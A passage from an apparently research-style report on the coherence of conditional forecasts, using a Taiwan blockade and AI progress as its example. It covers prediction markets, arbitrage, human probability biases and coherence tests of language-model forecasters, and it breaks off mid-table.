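If news raises w by 10 points without changing either expected price, the oil price rises by a tenth of the gap between them. Leigh and colleagues found that it rose by about $1 a barrel, so the gap was about $10. With oil at $35 and the chance of war at 75%, this implies a price of $37.50 with a war and $27.50 without one. Contracts for later delivery reacted less, with an effect of about $5 for June 2003, $2 for the end of that year, and close to zero for 2004 and 2005.

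The same method implies that war would lower the S&P 500 index of American shares by about 15%. This estimate is much less certain than the one for oil. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3% to 26%, and other versions of the calculation gave estimates from 2% to 44%. One likely reason for the spread is that the Saddam Security's price reacted to news more slowly than share prices did, so comparing changes over a day or less misses part of the effect.

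Prices of options on a share index, which pay out if the index ends above or below a stated level, also gave a distribution of outcomes. They implied a 70% chance that war would lower share prices by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of a larger fall. A small chance of disaster accounted for much of the average, so the average poorly described the typical war. The same could be true of a blockade of Taiwan, in which case a forecast of the average delay to AI would hide the most important cases.

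Leigh and colleagues thought the betting price and the oil price were both responding to political news. They did not claim that the first moved the second, only that news which raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points also raised the oil price by about a dollar. Some of that news could have changed the expected oil price even without a war, for example by signalling years of tension in the region. They controlled for one rival explanation, a crisis in Venezuela's oil industry, using the yield on the state oil company's bonds.

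The estimates held up fairly well. *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009) reports that the relationships continued after the original data ended. When the war's immediate consequences turned out better than expected, the industries and countries that had been most sensitive to war news recovered. *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets* (Rigobon and Sack) used a different statistical method and also found that the risk of war lowered share prices and raised oil prices.

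Applying this method to Taiwan would be difficult. The probability of the Iraq war moved by about 40 points within months, which made its effect visible. If the chance of a blockade rises from 5% to 8%, and a blockade would lower AI's chance of reaching the threshold by 20 points, the overall chance falls by only 0.6 points. A single announcement from an AI company could easily move that chance by more. Share prices of chip firms might show a clearer reaction, but they would measure lost profits rather than delayed AI.

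### How much money incoherent prices leave behind

Markets have an advantage over the mismatched Metaculus forecasts because traders can profit by correcting prices that contradict each other (arbitrage). For example, a trader who buys a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes for 95 cents receives $1 whichever outcome occurs.

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such trades on Polymarket, a large betting site that runs on a blockchain. They covered markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025 and estimated that traders had made almost $40 million:

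| Source of the profit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| "Yes" and "no" on one question not adding up to $1 | $10.6 million |
| Mutually exclusive outcomes not adding up to $1 | $29.0 million |
| Two logically linked markets contradicting each other | $0.1 million |

The last row matters most for joint forecasts. In an invented example, one market prices a Republican victory in Georgia at 60 cents, while contracts on all the possible Republican winning margins together cost 55 cents in another. A trader who buys every Republican margin for 55 cents and every non-Republican winner for 40 cents spends 95 cents and is certain to collect $1.

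Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 American elections. It flagged 1,576 as dependent. A program and then a manual check reduced these to 13 pairs that allowed true arbitrage, and traders had made a measurable profit on only a few of them. Among 2,267 other pairs, on subjects such as sport and the economy, they found no such pairs. They probably missed some, because the model often made mistakes and they compared only markets with the same topic and closing date. They would not have compared a market on a war by 2030 with one on chip output in 2032.

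The $40 million is probably far too high. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted a profit only if they could trace how the trader had locked it in. For the same twelve months they found $291,424, about 1% of the comparable $29.0 million. The earlier study had grouped each trader's purchases over about an hour. A trader who bought "yes" at 40 cents and "no" at 55 cents 45 minutes later would appear to have made a riskless 5 cents, even though the price of "no" could have risen in the meantime. Gebele and colleagues counted purchases only if the trader completed them within about ten seconds, or within ten minutes if the trader held a complete set until the market resolved. This may exclude some slower but genuine arbitrage.

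They also left out the table's first row, because "yes" and "no" on Polymarket are two views of a single list of orders. In one week's 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two views, all apparently glitches in the data feed.

### Why gaps persist

Small profits could mean that prices are nearly coherent, or that traders see the gaps and leave them open. Polymarket offers a good test, because traders can cash in some combinations of "no" contracts immediately but have to hold the equivalent "yes" combinations until the event resolves. In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the "yes" combinations and only 36 in the "no" combinations. Under Polymarket's older trading system, which offered no early exit from either, mispricing was about equally common in both. This suggests that many gaps stay open because closing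 them would tie up traders' money.

Tying up money costs traders far more on long-term questions. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, $1 in six years is worth 79 cents today. Unless the exchange pays interest, a complete set of outcomes for 2032 could sell for anywhere from 79 cents to $1, and no one would have a reason to buy it for the guaranteed payout.

Fees have a similar effect. Tradesports charged 0.4%, while Polymarket had no per-trade fee in the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied. Thin trading matters more, because a gap is worth closing only if enough contracts are for sale at the wrong price. The largest possible profit from a typical opportunity in the linked election markets was around $100. A trader also has to place several orders, and if only some go through, she is left with a bet that could lose money.

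Finally, two markets that look equivalent may have different rules. A market on whether a Democrat will win Montana differs slightly from one on whether Kamala Harris will, since the party could replace her. Rules can also fail to cover what happens. When officials declared two winners at the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, Polymarket's format allowed only one.

### Logical and probable links

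Arbitrage can enforce a link between two markets only if the link is certain. "China invades Taiwan by 2028" should never cost more than "China invades Taiwan by 2030", because the first event guarantees the second. But someone who bets that the winner of a swing state will also win the presidency can lose, however close the correlation. Most of the language model's false alarms in the Polymarket study came from weaker links of this sort or from confusing different elections.

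The link between a blockade and AI progress is also only probabilistic. If one market prices a blockade (C) at 5 cents and another prices an AI milestone (A) at 49 cents, P(A\|C) could be anything from 0% to 100%, so arbitrage between the two markets can't correct a bad conditional forecast.

Adding conditional markets makes the law of total probability enforceable. Suppose C costs 5 cents, A given C costs 30, A given not C costs 50, and A costs only 40 when it should cost 49. A trader can buy one contract on A, sell one of each conditional contract, and buy a fifth of a contract on C:

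| What happens | A | A given C | A given not C | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | +60 | −70 | 0 | +19 | +9 cents |
| C without A | −40 | +30 | 0 | +19 | +9 cents |
| A without C | +60 | 0 | −50 | −1 | +9 cents |
| Neither | −40 | 0 | +50 | −1 | +9 cents |

Her profit is 9 cents in every case, but if the exchange demands full collateral for each part of the trade, she has to put up $1.61. A return of 5.6% over six years is worse than a savings account, so the incoherence could easily persist. If traders did correct it, they would probably raise the price of A without asking whether 30% was right.

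### Markets on Taiwan and AI

One market on the play-money site Manifold, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, is almost exactly the kind of conditional forecast this report covers. Its creator wanted to know whether disruption to the chip industry would outweigh a boost from military research. In December 2025 the price was 18%, so traders thought a war would probably not bring powerful AI sooner. But only about 15 people had traded. They are due a refund if there is no war, but they could wait decades for it because the market closes in 2070.

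It is also unclear how anyone would settle the market. If a war happens soon enough, the creator plans to use a Metaculus question on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. That forecast might move after an invasion, but the change would reflect forecasters' views of the war rather than its actual effect on AI. As one commenter pointed out, nobody will see what would have happened without the war. A better design would be a pair of markets on whether AI reaches a stated threshold by a stated date, one conditional on war and the other on peace. The gap between them would still not isolate the effect of war, but one of them could resolve on observable facts.

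A larger Manifold market, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, covers only the condition. It stood at 32% in May 2026, with more than 900 traders. It resolves according to a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave an invasion by 2028 a 10% chance in November 2025. Both forecasts could be right only if an invasion is much more likely in 2028 and 2029 than in the two years before. If none has happened by the start of 2028, the chance of one in the next two years would have to be 24%.

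The rules require at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel to deploy to Taiwan with the aim of taking control of the main island. A blockade alone would not count, so the 32% is not a forecast of C, which includes blockades. Several traders seem not to have known the rule. One asked about a "massive, successful blockade", and another complained that the uncertainty made a fair price hard to work out.

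### Combinatorial markets

Running a separate contract for every combination of events becomes impractical as the number of events grows. Twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations, and most of those contracts would never attract both a buyer and a seller. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed a single market in which people can bet on any combination, so that the prices form a complete joint distribution.

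The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned to use this idea for geopolitics. According to *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), the agency's Policy Analysis Market would have offered contracts on matters such as Egypt's economic growth and American troop withdrawals, and on combinations of events. The Pentagon cancelled the project after press reports about it appeared in July 2003.

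Combinatorial markets avoid the need for a matching buyer and seller by having a computer program, the market maker, take the other side of every trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, gives a formula for its prices. If all combinations start out equally likely, the price of combination i is:

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ / b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ / b)

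Here qᵢ is the number of $1 contracts on combination i that traders have bought from the program, minus any they have sold to it. (Adding a constant to each q gives unequal starting prices.) The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move a price. The prices always add up to $1. A trader who changes the prices and then holds her contracts until the end makes a profit of:

b × ln(new price / old price)

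The prices in this expression are those of the combination that happens, so the profit is b times the improvement in the log score. Each trader makes money by improving on the previous forecast and loses money by making it worse.

Suppose the market opens with the four probabilities in the first table and b is $100. A trader thinks AI would have a 50% chance of reaching the threshold under a blockade, not 30%. She bets on A given C until the price agrees with her:

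| | Old price | New price | Her profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | 1.5% | 2.5% | +$51.08 |
| C without A | 3.5% | 2.5% | −$33.65 |
| A without C | 47.5% | 47.5% | $0 |
| Neither | 47.5% | 47.5% | $0 |

If there is no blockade, the trader neither gains nor loses, as with a refund. The chance of a blockade stays at 5%, while the overall chance of A rises from 49% to 50%, so the forecasts remain coherent without any arbitrage. Hanson proved that when there are at least three combinations, only the logarithmic rule always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged. Under other rules, a bet about AI conditional on a blockade could also move the price of a blockade.

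If the market includes the chip shortage S, the same bet on A given C also changes the market's probability of S given C, because AI progress during a blockade would suggest that chip supply had held up. Someone who expects AI to advance despite a shortage should bet on A given both C and S instead.

Calculating the prices is the main technical difficulty. With 100 yes-or-no events there are about 10³⁰ combinations, too many to list. A Bayesian network avoids listing them by storing a small table for each event. If no event depends directly on more than two others, 400 numbers are enough. But some bets don't fit the network. Suppose it assumes that a blockade (C) affects AI progress (A) only through chip supply (S). Traders can bet on S given C and on A given S, but a direct bet on A given C would introduce a second route from C to A, which the network cannot store. *Price Updating in Combinatorial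 Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2012) identifies which bets preserve a network's structure and describes ways to approximate the others.

Some evidence suggests that a market maker improves accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared markets that used a logarithmic market maker with markets where traders traded directly with each other, using 147 questions and more than 1,300 forecasters. The logarithmic markets were more accurate, and their advantage seemed largest when few people were trading. This is encouraging for obscure questions, such as AI progress during a blockade, but the comparison did not test bets on combinations of events.

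Hanson and his colleagues eventually built combinatorial markets with funding from IARPA. The first, DAGGRE, covered world events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions open at a time and 300 users a month (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2013, *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*). It paid its users but did not reward accuracy. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology, and the team planned for ten times as many questions and users, with no pay. According to Hanson's blog post *Announcing*, DAGGRE could calculate exact prices efficiently as long as the network was close to a tree, meaning that it had few loops. These projects showed that the software could run a joint forecast of about 100 events, but their size does not show whether betting on combinations made the forecasts more accurate.

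Rewarding accuracy would not by itself produce good forecasts of unlikely branches. The trader in the example gains $51.08 or loses $33.65 with equal probability if there is a blockade, but she puts the chance of a blockade at only 5%, so her expected profit is 44 cents. To raise that profit to $100, the sponsor would have to set b at about $23,000. If the opening prices were right, the sponsor could then expect to pay traders up to about $20,000 in total, and only about 3% of that would reward better forecasts of AI progress under a blockade.

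## What coherence tests of people show

Crowd forecasts or market prices may contradict each other only because different people made them. Psychologists can rule this out by asking the same people several related questions, or by splitting one group in two and changing only the question.

### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended that year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

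The second event is a part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone (p < .01). (These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.) Tversky and Kahneman call this error the conjunction fallacy. They found smaller effects in two similar tests:

| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
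|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group in Istanbul never saw the invasion mentioned. The common objection that people read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion" therefore can't explain the result. But no single forecaster contradicted himself, and the experiment doesn't show which group was further off. The first group may have forgotten about Poland and answered too low.

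### Why a cause makes its effect seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is larger, and it raises their estimate of the second. Suppose a forecaster gave the invasion a 1% chance, and a suspension a 30% chance if the invasion happened. Her probability for both should be 0.3%, but imagining the invasion leading to a suspension brings the 30% to mind.

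Another of their experiments supports this. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, and they averaged 45% on it. A separate group estimated the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, and averaged 59%. Because their average was lower than this, the students who made the error were not simply answering the conditional question by mistake, but their answers may have shifted towards the conditional percentage.

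Students made about half as many errors when the two parts of a statement had no causal link. When they had to choose the more probable of two statements about a "Mr. F.", 58% picked "heart attack and over 55" over "heart attack". Only 29% picked the combined statement when it gave the heart attack to Mr. F. and the age to an unrelated Mr. G.

Tversky and Kahneman designed these problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make them in ordinary forecasting.

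### Support theory

Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative G is:

s(H) / [s(H) + s(G)]

Here s(H) is the support for a description H, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. Unpacking H, which means listing its parts, brings more evidence to mind and raises s(H).

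Suppose a forecaster is estimating whether AI will reach the threshold if Taiwan is blockaded. For her, "AI reaches the threshold anyway" has a support of 30 and "AI misses it" has a support of 70, so she says 30%. Someone then expands the first description to "AI reaches the threshold anyway, through chips already installed, more efficient software or factories outside Taiwan". If its support rises to 45, her forecast becomes 45 / (45 + 70), or 39%, although she has learned nothing new.

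Checking that the two probabilities add up to 100% would not reveal the problem. The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that people's probabilities for two complementary outcomes add up to 100%, but the total tends to exceed 100% when there are more outcomes. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) explains that someone judging one possibility lumps the others together, which reduces their support. Suppose four equally plausible outcomes have a support of 25 each, but any three of them have only 60 when lumped together. Each outcome then gets 25 / (25 + 60), or 29%, and the total is 118%.

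### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock found much larger totals when he tested political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment*. In one exercise, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, experts first judged whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%. They then judged detailed scenarios that combined separatist election results, the referendum, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. The total rose to an average of 158%, according to Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

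Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually more accurate, but they did worse in this exercise, with probabilities that added up to 209% on average. The experts then had to adjust their numbers to add up to 100%, after which the foxes were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs.

The adjustment did not fix the forecasts because imagining scenarios does not inflate the probability of every outcome equally. Suppose an expert starts with a 20% chance that Canada breaks up. After she imagines detailed scenarios, her probabilities total 68% for break-up and 90% for survival, or 158% together. Scaling these down to total 100% gives a 43% chance of a break-up, more than double her original forecast.

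LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that imagining a scenario inflated its probability more when it involved change than when it preserved the status quo. The effect was also larger for experts in the subject than for professionals from other fields. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards their scenarios. LeCompte calls the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy limited. Still, a war is a large change, so a panel of Taiwan specialists working through detailed invasion scenarios would meet most of the conditions that increased the inflation.

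### Errors with conditional forecasts

In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Tetlock and Dan Gardner later acknowledged that the forecasting exercises in the book had not measured skill at conditional forecasts. Most of the evidence on conditional errors comes from other tasks.

One error is to confuse P(A\|C) with P(C\|A). A 1982 review of the medical literature on breast cancer found that physicians misunderstood how the chance of a positive X-ray given cancer relates to the overall chances of cancer and of a positive X-ray, according to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. An invented example shows how the same mistake could affect a forecast about Taiwan. Suppose a blockade has a 5% chance this year. China holds an unusually large naval exercise in 80% of years with a blockade and in 20% of years without one. The chance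 of a blockade given an exercise is then:

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 17%

An analyst who sees the exercise and says 80% has swapped the two conditional probabilities. She has also neglected the base rate, which put the chance of a blockade at 5% before the news.

People can also exaggerate how much a condition matters. The students' estimate that 59% of men over 55 had had a heart attack was almost certainly far too high. One cause among experts is overconfidence in their own theories. Tetlock found that they almost always calculated probabilities as if their view of the world were correct. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that AI progress depends heavily on Taiwan's chips. Under a blockade, AI has a 20% chance of reaching the threshold if she is right and a 60% chance if she is wrong. Her forecast for a blockade should be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%. If she says 20% instead,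 and gives AI a 50% chance without a blockade, she estimates that a blockade lowers the chance by 30 points when she should estimate 18.

When events actually happened, Tetlock's experts changed their minds too little. He compared their new beliefs with those that Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating on evidence, prescribed given their earlier odds:

| | Share of the prescribed change after a wrong forecast | Share after a correct forecast |
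|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 19% | 80% |
| Foxes | 59% | 60% |

An expert who is 70% sure of a theory might give an event an 80% chance if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence in the theory should fall to 44%. At these rates, a hedgehog's confidence would fall only to 65% and a fox's to about 55%.

The hedgehogs seem to have been defending their earlier views, since they updated readily when the news was good. The foxes updated too little by the same amount whether the news was good or bad, so they may instead have overstated beforehand how much the event would tell them. If so, experts asked in advance how a blockade would change their forecasts may predict larger changes than they would actually make. The language models in the Freeciv tests did the opposite, updating too much once they had learned a fact.

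### What reduces the errors

Seeing related questions side by side isn't enough, because most of the students in the health survey made the error with both questions in front of them. Small changes to the questions helped much more:

| Version of the health survey | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 | 31% |
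| Counts out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Counts, after also estimating the number of men over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The second and fourth versions made students think about the condition separately before combining it with the outcome. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people work with frequencies (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). In this experiment, using counts alone removed more than half of the errors, but a quarter of students still made them.

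In another test by Tversky and Kahneman, students made this kind of error about as often when they played for real money as when they imagined playing. They chose a sequence of colours that would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing.

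The evidence on training is weaker. Only 28% of 62 advanced students who had taken statistics courses made the error in the original health survey, but they came from a different university, so the courses may not explain the whole difference. Statistical training didn't help in tests where people saw only one version of a question. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock describes teaching forecasters about the flood example. He links it to another mistake, in which ordinary forecasters give Syria's president nearly the same chance of losing power within six months as within twelve. Forecasts of a blockade by 2030 and by 2035 could have the same problem.

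Expertise in a subject only sometimes makes people's probability judgements more coherent. The few studies of experts' coherence that Wright and colleagues found had conflicting results. Self-rated snooker experts were more coherent than self-rated novices, but professional restaurant managers gave incoherent probabilities for the causes of restaurant failure. Wright and colleagues argue that good probability judgements depend on practice with prompt feedback, which weather forecasters get every day. Specialists on a Taiwan blockade have had no such practice in forecasting one.

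### Are coherent people more accurate?

Two earlier studies by Wright and colleagues found no relationship between how coherent people were and how well calibrated they were. (A person is well calibrated if, for example, the events she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.) In one of the studies, they also calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's marginal and conditional forecasts. These calculated probabilities were no better calibrated than people's direct estimates of the same combinations.

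This doesn't contradict the proof that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score. That alternative is a particular correction of the same person's forecasts, so a coherent person can still score worse than an incoherent one who knows more.

Other research is more favourable to coherence. *Boosting intelligence analysts judgment accuracy* reports that a 2013 study by Karvetski and colleagues made people's probabilities more accurate by adjusting them to obey the rules. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) helps explain the mixed results. Following the rules is part of getting the right answer in some tasks, such as the naval-exercise example, while in others coherence only suggests that someone knows the subject. The study found support for both effects, but giving more weight to coherent people's judgments sometimes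 reduced accuracy.

Estimating the chance that AI reaches a threshold during a blockade is mainly the second kind of task, since no rule of probability gives the 30%. Wright and colleagues still recommend enforcing coherence when events are too distant to check, because coherence is the only quality anyone can ensure.

### "China invades, the fabs stop, AI stalls"

This story has the same structure as the one about Poland, with an extra step. Each part seems to cause the next, so a reader asked for its probability will tend to focus on how much losing the fabs (chip factories) would hurt AI progress and think too little about how unlikely the invasion is. In the first table, the chance that China blockades or invades Taiwan and AI misses the threshold is 3.5%. The story must be less likely than that, because it excludes blockades without an invasion and also requires the fabs to stop. Adding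 a date, a trigger or an American response would make it more convincing but even less likely.

The story can also distort the conditional forecast. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to favour outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways. AI could reach the threshold despite a war in several ways, but none makes as good a story as the fabs shutting down. A forecaster who has just read the story may therefore set P(A\|C) too low.

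Such stories are still useful, according to Tversky and Kahneman, for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. Someone who has never thought about Taiwan, for example, may well underestimate the risk to AI progress. But a story's probability should be calculated from the probabilities of its parts, preferably expressed as counts. In the first table, 50 of every 1,000 futures include a blockade or invasion, and AI misses the threshold in 35 of those.

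## What coherence tests of language models show

Language models often forecast one question at a time, each in a new chat, without access to their earlier answers. A model that has put the probability of a blockade of Taiwan at 5% won't have that number when it forecasts chip output in another chat. Its forecasts can therefore contradict each other for a reason that doesn't apply to a human analyst, who would remember the estimate she had just made.

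Language models are also far easier to test than people. Tversky and Kahneman had to recruit hundreds of students to answer a question or two each, whereas Potash (2026) put 1,590 linked questions to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about $4 in *Latent Coherence*. Researchers can check whether the answers agree without waiting to see if a war or a chip shortage happens.

### Ten checks from 2024

Later studies build on *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, in which Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles. They had a model write logically related questions, such as "Will both happen?", then asked the forecasting models each question separately and checked the answers against ten rules. The table below shows six of the rules, written for a blockade (C), a chip shortage (S) and AI reaching the threshold (A).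 Each cell gives the figure for questions from forecasting sites first, then the figure for news questions.

| Check | Rule | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A guarantees B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
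| Conditional | P(C) × P(A\|C) = P(C and A) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(C) × P(S\|C) × P(A\|C and S) = P(all three) | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(C) × P(A\|C) + P(not C) × P(A\|not C) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

To decide what counts as a failure, Paleka and colleagues measured how much a trader could be sure of winning from the model. Suppose it gives A a 50% chance and "not A" a 60% chance. Treat these as prices set by Hanson's logarithmic market maker, with b at $1. A trader can move them to about 45% and 55%, and she then makes the same profit whether or not A happens. With f as the forecast for A and g as the forecast for "not A", that profit is:

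−2 ln[ √(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g) ]

If two forecasts should add up to 100% but are 50% and 60%, the trader gains 1 cent, which is the threshold for a failure. The same ten-point error gives the trader more when one of the forecasts is near 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts of 1% and 89% give the trader nearly 6 cents.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the simple conditional check on 41% of the site questions and 66% of the news questions. Some of these failures were probably noise, because a model that answers a reworded question differently more than half the time will break most other rules too, even if it has no particular trouble with conditional questions.

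### Joint forecasts on ForecastBench

ForecastBench originally scored joint forecasts against real outcomes. Half of the 1,000 questions in each round were combination questions, which joined two ordinary questions and required probabilities for all four joint outcomes (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025).

Language models in 2024 did badly on questions about combinations of two events. On single questions, the best model had a Brier score of 0.122 and superforecasters had 0.096 (lower is better). When combination questions were included, the gap more than doubled, with the best model, GPT-4o, at 0.130 and superforecasters at 0.076. The best model's score got worse even though combinations should be easier to score well on, because each of the four outcomes is usually less likely than a single event. Forecasting 25% for all four gives an average score of 0.19, while forecasting 50% on a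 single question gives 0.25.

But the superforecasters never answered a combination question. Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the two events were independent, so forecasts of 60% and 30% became an 18% chance of both. They point out that this understates what people could do, since a person could allow for the link between, say, a recession and a fall in share prices. The human benchmark therefore contains no human judgment about how events are connected. GPT-4o did worse than simple multiplication of good forecasts, and it might have done better by multiplying its own.

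ForecastBench appears to have since dropped these questions. Slides from ForecastBench (2025) still listed 500 of them per round. After a relaunch that autumn, each round had 500 questions in total, half from forecasting sites and half from datasets, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. *The copier line* describes the same make-up in August 2026. AI systems have probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but this result therefore covers only single questions.

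### One question per chat, or all of them together

The most thorough recent test uses share prices. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four bands and asked about all 14 events that one can build from them, such as "the lowest band" or "either of the middle two", each in a separate session. ("Dutch book" is a gambler's term for arbitrage.)

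Their measure is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee for each dollar staked. In one example, a model gave 40.00% to the band just below zero and 38.33% to the band just above it, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave 81.67% to the two bands together. A trader who buys a third of a $1 contract on each band and sells a third of a contract on the two together makes 1.1 cents whatever the outcome. This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make all the answers coherent, measured by the answer that moves furthest, so at least one answer here has to move by at least 1.1 percentage points.

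The models differed enormously. The average profit was 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15, ahead of much stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so general ability doesn't guarantee coherence. Andrews and Sarkar then used it to find out what makes incoherence worse:

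- Joint questions did. When they added questions about two stocks at once, the guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 cents. Adding questions can only raise this measure, so they also compared sets of equal size, and the sets with tighter logical links still did worse.
- So did irrelevant remarks. Telling the model that the user's phone battery was at 70%, or that the user felt optimistic, made its answers less coherent. The worst of these remarks increased the profit about tenfold.
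- Real information could also hurt. Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.
- Long horizons were worse than short ones. For one day's return two, five or ten years ahead, on the condition that the company was still listed, the profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

The last two findings matter for forecasting how a blockade of Taiwan would affect AI progress. A system that searches for news separately for each question will retrieve different headlines when it forecasts a blockade and when it forecasts AI progress under one. Such a forecast also requires long-range conditional questions, although a company's delisting is a much milder condition than a war.

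The incoherence nearly disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in a single request. What remained was about what rounding would produce. Averaging five separate answers helped much less, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same contrast on 30 scenarios built from ForecastBench questions. It tested whether rewording changed the answer, whether probabilities added up to 100%, and whether a part ever got a higher probability than the whole. When the questions were asked in separate chats, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B from 2024, also improved markedly. The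 samples were small, with ten scenarios per rule, none of the questions was conditional, and the rates don't measure how large the violations were. Still, the drop is too large to be chance, and it supports Filbry and colleagues' view that models can apply the rules but lack a shared memory between chats.

Answers given together may be no more accurate. A model that has just given 49% for A can subtract to get its answer for "not A", and can choose P(A\|C) so that the weighted average equals 49%. If the 49% was a poor guess, the other numbers will still be consistent with it.

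### The law of total probability

Potash tested newer models on the rule that matters most for conditional pairs. Each item gave the model some records and asked for three kinds of probability in separate calls: that of an outcome, that of a hidden fact, and that of the outcome given each version of the fact. In one item, three sources disagreed about whether a textile plant would close. The hidden fact was whether one of them, a newspaper, was careful or careless. The correct answers were a 25.8% chance that it was careful, an 11.4% chance of closure if so, and a 37.4% chance if not. The overall chance of closure must then be:

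0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by the component probabilities it gave. He measured the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which moving from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as moving from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some items in three wordings to see which gaps persisted when the wording changed.

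| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08* | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27* | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28* | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35* | 1,100 |

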